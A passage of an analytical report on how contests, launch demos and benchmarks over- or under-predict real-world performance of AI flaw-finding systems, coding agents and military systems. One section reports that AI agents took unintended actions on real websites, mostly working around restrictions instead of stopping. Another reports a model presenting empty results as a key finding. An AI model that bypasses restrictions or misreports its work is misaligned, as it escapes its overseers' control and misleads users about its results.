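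Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it received data too slowly. The round-by-round scores show that it built its entire lead over the idle machine in the first 30 rounds. Over the remaining 66, it scored slightly less than the idle machine would have. The contest provided good evidence that a machine could find and repair flaws without human help, but little that it could keep doing so for a whole day.

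### Last place among human teams

The next day, Mayhem entered DEF CON's Capture the Flag tournament, in which expert teams attack and defend software. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's contest, said any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. But it was less than 2% behind the team in fourteenth place, and Brumley reports that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), called that year's game a "drastic departure" from earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how Mayhem would have done in the usual format.

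Brumley also mentored the human team that won. He thought Mayhem was better at precision and brute force, and people at abstraction, intuition and creativity. Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find, while a person could invent a new kind of attack.

### What ForAllSecure sold

Mayhem had worked on ordinary software before the contest. Carnegie Mellon researchers had used it to report 1,200 crashes in programs for Debian, a version of Linux, according to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. The company then spent two years preparing Mayhem for DARPA's system. From about 2017 the company had to port Mayhem back to Linux from "this artificial environment DARPA created", as Brumley put it in ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019).

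In an early trial, Mayhem took about 60 hours on one workstation to find more than ten bugs in objdump, a common programmer's tool that others had already fuzzed heavily. Mayhem had handled the whole process itself in Las Vegas, but in this trial an engineer sorted and reported the crashes each morning, and the code's maintainer wrote the repairs.

Customers' software also lacked the automatic tests Mayhem needed to check safely whether a repair had broken something. Brumley recalled asking companies how they tested a program and hearing, "we put it on a vehicle and we fly the vehicle".

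ForAllSecure eventually concentrated on finding flaws and left automatic repair for later. The company's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* attributes the delay to the law rather than the technology. Lawyers had warned that a customer who let Mayhem alter a supplier's program might breach the licence or lose the right to support, a problem that didn't arise in DARPA's contest because it had no licences.

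The same announcement made Mayhem available across the US military and intelligence agencies, under a contract worth up to $45 million. Brumley presented the product as an aid to human experts, not a replacement, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. Trail of Bits also adapted its contest machine for commercial code audits (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018, *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*). The contest therefore predicted the machines' usefulness for finding flaws well, but predicted their use for repairing flaws without human approval poorly.

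### The 2025 final

*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the 2025 contest, describes the 2016 contest as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The 2025 contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real programs, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

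These are the main results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws, which it had first given as 70.

| Measure | Final result |
|---|---|
| Code searched | More than 54 million lines |
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 |
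| Repairs for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

The systems repaired 68% of the 63 planted flaws, and 80% of the ones they found. DARPA incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

These totals count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a user of just one system should not expect it to find 86%. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, submitted 34 correct pairs of a proof and a repair, while the seven systems together repaired 54 flaws, planted and real.

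The $152 figure is the average cost of one success of any kind, such as a proof, a repair or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The same slides give total spending as $359,000, which would pay for about 2,400 successes at that rate. The seven systems could not have had that many even if each had proved and repaired every flaw, so the average must either count repeated submissions for the same flaw or leave out some of the spending. Dividing total spending by the 54 repaired flaws gives about $6,600 each. That is far more than $152, although it overstates what one user would pay because seven teams were duplicating each other's work.

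### Planted flaws and real ones

Organisers plant flaws so that they can count what each system missed and give all the teams the same problems. They wrote most of the 2025 flaws by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that language models could not simply recall the answers from their training data. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but the software may have contained 20 or 2,000, so nobody can calculate what share they missed. The count of 18 is also unsettled, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found 25 real flaws and 12 repairs in the contest's records in *SoK*, a study by organisers and members of several teams.

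But planted flaws are not a random sample of real ones. The organisers made some easy to find because they wanted to test repair. Others were artificial, labelled back doors that a system only had to delete. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only four of the 23 in Java code.

The organisers also narrowed the search. In two-thirds of the scored tasks, the systems received a recent change to a program and had to check it for new flaws. The changes with a planted flaw were at most 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. A short change was therefore a strong hint of a planted flaw, though Zhang and colleagues do not report that any team used it. Of the 22 flaws that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in these tasks.

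The results for real flaws in C suggest that the planted ones were easier to repair. DARPA reported similar success rates for planted flaws in C and Java, yet the systems repaired none of the six real flaws they found in C. If each real flaw had an 80% chance of repair, all six would go unrepaired about once in 16,000 times. Fewer teams may have found each real flaw, leaving fewer chances to repair it, which could partly explain the result.

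### Full disks and wrong repairs

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to system crashes. Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits' system in second place. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori were competitive until about the middle of the final, then almost stopped scoring. The likely trigger was Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing. Lacrosse came last. It stopped working after its main computer ran out of memory, and its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

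Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. As in 2016, avoiding breakdowns helped a team's score a great deal. The scores are therefore a weak guide to the quality of each team's methods, but they do measure reliability, which matters to users because a system can't find anything once it has filled its disk.

Some repairs also failed in ways that automatic checks missed. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws, along with proofs, to two simpler AI tools and had experts read every repair that passed those checks. The experts judged 38% of the repairs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to be wrong, and 46% of those from a minimal repair program. A typical mistake was to stop an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions without removing its cause. The best contest systems did better, but 16%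 of Atlantis's repairs and 21% of those from Trail of Bits' system were wrong. If errors are independent, someone who accepted ten of Atlantis's repairs without reading them would have an 83% chance of accepting at least one wrong repair.

### After the systems became public

The rules required all seven finalists to publish their systems, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said this was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". DARPA and its partners also set aside $1.4 million for teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

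Seven months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not work on a new project without its original cloud environment. Their judgement is slightly harsh, since three of the other teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally. Chin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study with Zhang, were introducing their own solution to the problem.

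That solution is a common framework that runs such systems on one computer. Moving three of Atlantis's flaw-finding components into it took about eight working days in total. Chin and colleagues then ran them on eight open-source projects, for up to 24 hours each, and found ten previously unknown bugs. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six.

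This is better evidence of usefulness than the contest score, because the bugs were real and the maintainers had no stake in the result. But the trial was small, and people reviewed every repair before sending it. Chin and colleagues don't say whether the maintainers used the machine's repairs or wrote their own.

Maintainers have little time to review bug reports. Curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. DARPA's scoring penalised wrong submissions, but lightly. If half of a system's submissions for a task were wrong, it lost only 6% of its points for that task, which hardly reflects the time a volunteer has to spend reading such reports.

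### AI flaw-finding in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software.

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to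 the search, so the organisations might have found many of the same flaws with older models and the same money.

Users' reports were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These organisations could see the model's failures and successes, but they were also Anthropic's partners.

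Curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

Curl was also in the 2025 final, where the organisers had planted six flaws in it, so there was certain to be something to find. In the real curl, the model may have found so little because earlier tools had left few flaws. A single result is not enough to tell whether the search was weak or the code was clean.

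Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which matters more than the contests had made it seem.

### Did the contests predict too little?

In 2019, Brumley agreed with an interviewer that the technology of the first contest would take another 10 to 15 years to become normal. He expected that customers would eventually be able to buy "a self-defending computer system". Automated flaw-finding arrived earlier than he forecast. Less than seven years later, a general-purpose model was finding flaws in the world's main operating systems, and it was not limited to the kinds a programmer had listed in advance. The evidence for unsupervised repair is much weaker, so his forecast for the complete system may still prove about right.

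The 2025 final also gave too low an estimate of what such systems would soon be able to do. The competing systems used that year's language models, and crashes kept several systems from showing their full ability. Anthropic's announcement came only eight months later. A contest score measures a model together with its test setup, and either can improve quickly.

It is uncertain how much of the difference came from better models. By DARPA's count, the seven systems' use of language models in the final cost $82,000, less than a thousandth of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic was prepared to give its partners. Anthropic also chose which discoveries to announce, whereas DARPA had to report the planted flaws that no system found.

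The contest systems spread more slowly than DARPA had hoped. Its 2025 contest correctly suggested that AI would soon find many flaws in real software, but it was a poor guide to which systems would find them.

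## AI agents in launch demonstrations, benchmarks and real work

Unlike DARPA's contestants, a company launching an AI agent usually chooses the tasks, films them and publishes its own test results. The start-up Cognition did this in March 2024 when it announced Devin, an agent that writes software. Customers later tried Devin on their own work and published the results, so its launch can be compared with ordinary use.

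### Devin in videos and in use

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven demonstrations. In one, Devin built a website that ran the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. In others, it fixed a logarithm bug in an algebra library and did a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

Wu also gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems that people had reported in open-source projects. A system solves a problem if its fix passes the project's automatic tests. Devin was tested on a random quarter of the problems and solved 13.86% of them. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% for systems that were given the exact files to edit.

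That was a large advance, but Devin still failed on six problems out of seven. If the seven demonstration tasks had been as hard as the benchmark, and Cognition had shown the first seven it tried, the chance of all seven succeeding would have been about one in a million. Almost certainly, then, the tasks were easier, or Cognition chose them from a larger number of attempts, or both, but Wu did not say which.

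Cognition did not make Devin generally available until December 2024. A team at the AI company Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over a month and described each one in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025).

| Type of task | Tasks | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
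| Change existing code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team's first two tasks both succeeded, and anyone who had stopped there would have reported a perfect record.

The failures took up a lot of time because Devin rarely gave up. It spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, then wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern in which tasks succeeded, so it could not avoid these delays by choosing suitable tasks for Devin.

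An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, reported a similar experience in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one of ten tasks, the simplest, and partly completed another. The ten attempts cost $212.

The two tests together produced four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%, which is almost exactly the launch score. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample this small is compatible with true success rates from about 4% to 31%. Still, a reader who ignored the videos and looked only at the benchmark score would have had roughly the right expectations.

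### Progress since Devin

Devin's early results are a poor guide to current agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would need. Understanding AI lists METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, the month Devin became generally available; three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

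If the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 still held, Opus 4.6 would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of two to three hours.

Users' verdicts have changed too. Reviewers at Latent Space tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on every practical task they could think of before its release later in 2026, and placed it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". That is a much better review than Devin got, but it is hard to turn into a failure rate.

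### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Automatic tests check whether code does what it should. A project's maintainers will have to look after the code for years, so they merge it (add it to the project) only if it is also readable, documented and consistent with everything else.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often an AI agent's code passed tests with how often it was ready to merge. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 real problems from two large open-source projects. The people who originally solved them took between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent never saw the tests, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

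Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do the job properly. But the sample is very small. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were fit to merge, all four in a sample this size would be unfit about 6% of the time.

The rejected work could still save time if its faults were quick to find. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the average 1.3 hours that the original tasks took.

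In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison with reviewers who make such decisions in their own work. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. They did not know which patches were AI-written. The patches addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for faulty tests.

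The maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and not solving the problem.

That figure includes an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment is uncertain, because with a sample of 47 the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is still large.

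It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

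Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this by having the maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one of 27 problems, so overly strict tests can't explain much of the gap here.

### A trial with experienced programmers

An agent that writes mergeable code still may not save time, because people have to instruct it, wait for it and check its work. Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

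The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR and other experts had not expected a slowdown, because leading models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified at the time. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks.

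| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer results are consistent with zero effect, and METR also considers them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

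Launch videos leave out failures, whereas METR's second trial missed many of the programmers and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than the trial measured, but the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much larger.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but not obviously better. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group surveyed. METR suspects that they had in mind the earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

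### More code and fewer extra releases

Companies and open-source projects keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

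This is good evidence that the additional code was not obviously broken, but weaker evidence about its quality, because a firm reverses a change only when someone notices a fault and thinks the change is worth undoing. Clumsy code of the kind that METR's maintainers rejected could stay in place for years. The firm had also told its developers to raise output, and they could have done so partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. If the number of changes doubles and the share that goes wrong stays the same, the firm has twice as many to reverse.

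MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. The releases may have been bigger or better, but downloads did not rise as much as coding activity, which suggests that users gained much less than the volume of code implies.

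These findings are compatible because an agent can make one stage of the work much faster without doing the same for the whole. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it, and those stages may now limit how quickly the work gets done. Forecasts of the benefits of coding agents will probably be too high if they are based on how much code the agents write.

### Freelance projects and office work

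Most work has no automatic tests. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses a paying client's standard instead. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, worth a combined $144,000 and collected from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

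The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

The best result rose from about six of the 240 projects to about 38 in roughly eight months. Better models account for only part of that rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave them better tools and instructions. A client who had given Fable 5 all 240 projects would still have been dissatisfied with about 200 of them. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the July score probably understates what an agent can do now.

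The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average.

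The score of 65% was the share of requirements that the models met, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would still have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. The unmet requirements could also undermine the rest of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models.

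In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

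Some signs of progress do not show up in the averages. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Before the October results, Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch had started using the model for that work. Removing tasks once a model can do them is sensible for a test of what remains, but it means that a finding that models fail every task is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

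Epoch's results are probably consistent with the views of reviewers who called GPT-6 Astra a capable engineer. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

### One model with two scores

Changing the test setup can alter a score as much as changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored below 1%.

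GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% later that year. The software company MindStudio says OpenAI used an adapter that carried the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. In its launch chart, OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested in less favourable setups.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize reported both figures, which are quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. A reader who saw only Astra's 100% would not know that it trailed Fable by about nine points on the standard setup.

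The adapted setup is arguably reasonable if OpenAI's products normally keep the model's reasoning between steps, because a test that discards it would measure something no customer will use. But the standard setup is better for comparing companies because it treats every model alike. A customer who builds an agent with other tools may get neither result.

Benchmark scores don't show how long an agent takes to finish a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so speed improved more than the score did.

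A near-perfect score on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of the score on another. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which consists of long, messy jobs that an agent does by typing commands. That was the best result among the models MindStudio compared, but the same model had scored 99.9% on the puzzles.

### How companies restrict their agents

Companies rarely let agents run for as long as they do in benchmarks. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). They based their main results on the 86 surveyed systems in regular or pilot use.

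In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The limit is understandable, because an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right would complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

Human evaluation was the main way of checking 74% of the systems, and three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark of their own. More than half of the systems served the company's employees. The teams said they often start inside the company, where mistakes do less harm and someone can watch for them. Typical jobs include preparing insurance approval requests for doctors and helping engineers sort incidents.

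The instructions and checks around an agent depend on how a particular model behaves, so upgrading to a newer model can break them and make the agent worse. Some teams therefore keep an old model running alongside its replacement. They could not predict this problem from a higher benchmark score for the new model.

Like a driverless taxi's service area, these restrictions make an agent useful before it is reliable in general, so a successful deployment is evidence only about short, supervised work. Pan and colleagues studied systems that had already reached users, and they found many of their contacts through their own professional networks, so other companies may do worse. Their survey also ended a year ago, and companies may since have let stronger models take more steps.

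An agent's score doesn't clearly show how much supervision it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, an agent judged whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan and reported how confident it was. A rule then determined which judgments a clinician should check.

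OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, a hospital's clinicians would have had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4 would have required about a third more checking, even though the two models' benchmark scores were nearly the same.

Both figures are high for such a modest target. A clinician who never made a mistake could raise Sonnet 5's average to 76% by checking about 13% of its cases at random. The requirement was higher at least partly because Chatrath and colleagues wanted statistical evidence, from a separate batch of cases, that the arrangement would meet the target, and an average of just 76% would not have provided it.

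### Actions that a task score leaves out

A benchmark score usually records only whether the agent finished its task, not what else it did along the way. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unintended actions, some of them outside the test environment. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

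Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that models took on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An ordinary benchmark records a success when an agent gets around a restriction and completes the task, and it may score that agent higher than one that stops and asks. Devin kept attempting an impossible deployment, which wasted its users' time but damaged nothing. A more capable agent in the same position is more likely to find a workaround, including one that its users would have forbidden.

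The disclosures do not show how common such behaviour is. Nineteen cases could come from thousands of runs or from many millions, and a company can count only the cases it notices. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their cases, so a company with no published cases may have safer agents or may not have looked.

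## Which test conditions hid failures

DARPA's contests and the companies' launch videos left things out, as benchmark scores do, and these omissions hurt some kinds of prediction far more than others.

### Nine events and what followed

The table compares what a spectator would most naturally have concluded from each event with what happened later. "Unknown" means the public evidence is missing. The scores are judgements, and some are close calls. The table leaves out the 2004 desert race because no vehicle finished it.

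| Event | Can it be done? | When? | How reliable? | In what conditions? | Years until routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | Right | Too early | Too high | Too broad | Not yet, after 21 (supply convoys) |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Right | Too early | Too high | Too broad | 13 (taxis in part of one metropolitan area) |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | Right, with operators | Too early | Mixed | Too broad | Not yet, after 11 (disaster humanoids) |
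| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Right | Right for finding flaws, too early for repair | Too high | Too broad | Under 10 for finding; not yet for unsupervised repair |
| Tesla's video, 2016 | Unknown | Too early | Too high | Too broad | Almost 10 (part of Austin) |
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | Right | Right for test flights | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet, after 6 (combat) |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | Right | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
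| Devin's launch, 2024 | Right | Too early | Too high | Too broad | About 2 (supervised coding) |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | Right | Too late | Unknown | Too broad | Under 1 (finding flaws, by a different system) |

Spectators who concluded that a machine could do the task were right in eight of the nine cases. Tesla's video is the exception because viewers could not check whether anyone had helped the car. No event clearly gave the right impression of reliability or operating conditions. At the Robotics Challenge, the winning run made the robots look more reliable than they were, and the videos of falls made them look less reliable.

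Figures that counted the failures predicted real-world reliability better than the impression the events left did. The Ford-led team's calculation from the 2007 race and Devin's benchmark score both held up well.

### Seven conditions and the failures they hid

| Test condition | What it hid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing situations | Mistakes in situations that never came up | DARPA's races had no pedestrians, and in 2018 Uber's software failed to predict the path of one. |
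| Short exposure | Breakdowns that take hours or days to appear | WPI-CMU's Atlas robot broke down every few hours or days, but a contest run lasted one hour. |
| Supplied maps or information | Errors in perception | The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position. |
| Human rescue | Accidents that were about to happen | In 2007, officials paused the University of Pennsylvania's car before it could hit another robot. |
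| Cooperative surroundings | Trouble with others who do not give way | In 2005, officials stopped a slower robot so that Stanley could pass it. |
| Preparation for a known test | Weaknesses outside that test | Some teams in 2007 built vehicles for DARPA's site visit with parts they expected to replace. |
| Success scored without severity | Damage done on the way to a success | CSIRO tied for first place underground with only one of its four ground robots still moving. |

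Outsiders can usually learn from the published rules which situations were missing, how long a run lasted and what information the organisers supplied. They have more trouble detecting rescue, preparation and severity, because the evidence is in logs or people's memories. The public learned about Tesla's practice runs six years after the video, and only because of a lawsuit.

Short exposure also makes some of the other conditions hide more failures. For example, a supplied map is most accurate when it is new, so a one-day event will not show how a car copes after a road closes.

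These examples show that each condition can hide a failure, but not how much difference it makes. Measuring that requires testing the same system with and without the condition. Contest organisers rarely do this, but the US military does something close to it.

### Testing the same system twice

The Pentagon tests major weapons in two stages. In developmental testing, operators usually know in advance what will happen and are often more skilled than the system's eventual users. Operational testing comes later and is much less scripted. Typical troops operate and maintain the system in conditions as close to the field as safety and other constraints allow.

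*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study commissioned by the Pentagon, compared test results for 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004. It found that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests. It gives four likely reasons for the gap: developmental tests had highly trained users, no enemy countermeasures, scripted events, and functions that testers could only simulate. All four resemble conditions in DARPA's contests.

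Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the study's panel a striking example. During the developmental test of a vehicle with a turret, the vehicle stood still, ran on power from the base and had the contractor's technicians as operators. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicles around on their own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4%. If the rest of the vehicle failed equally often in both tests, the turret's failure rate rose by a factor of

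(0.604 / 0.396) ÷ (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 17.5

and the failure rate of the whole vehicle rose by a factor of 2.3.

Analysts can correct for part of such a gap by reweighting the old results. If rough ground makes up a tenth of the test but four-fifths of the expected missions, they can count failures there eight times as heavily. Reweighting the turret results to match the expected missions raised the turret's share only to 23.9%. Reweighting cannot account for conditions that nobody tested, such as operating the turret on the move.

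Some of the gap may come from scoring. The National Research Council notes that no rule requires the two kinds of test to define a failure in the same way, so stricter scoring in the operational test could make an unchanged system look worse. But reliability in service may be even lower than in the operational test, which usually lasts only a few months and uses a few prototypes, so it reveals little about wear and ageing.

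Figures from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also show that realistic testing exposes problems, though they are counts of problems rather than failure rates. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 83 operational tests and reports from fiscal year 2016. Significant problems appeared in 58 of them, and 30 uncovered significant problems that nobody had known about. The most common reason was the change to realistic users and surroundings. In one case, a new version of a ship's sonar detected test torpedoes effectively with highly skilled operators but missed its performance targets with typical crews.

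DOT&E judged that developmental testing should have revealed 35 of the 49 newly discovered problems, without the need for a full operational test. For example, a helmet display for Osprey pilots worked badly in bright sunlight, which the developers could have found by testing it outdoors on a sunny day.

Of the 179 problems that DOT&E identified, 130 were known before the operational test began. Some remained because the developers had not finished a repair or had underestimated the problem. The National Research Council found that half of 52 major systems missed their reliability thresholds between 2006 and 2011, yet all 52 went into full production. Better tests would have made little difference to those decisions, because the Pentagon already had the bad results.

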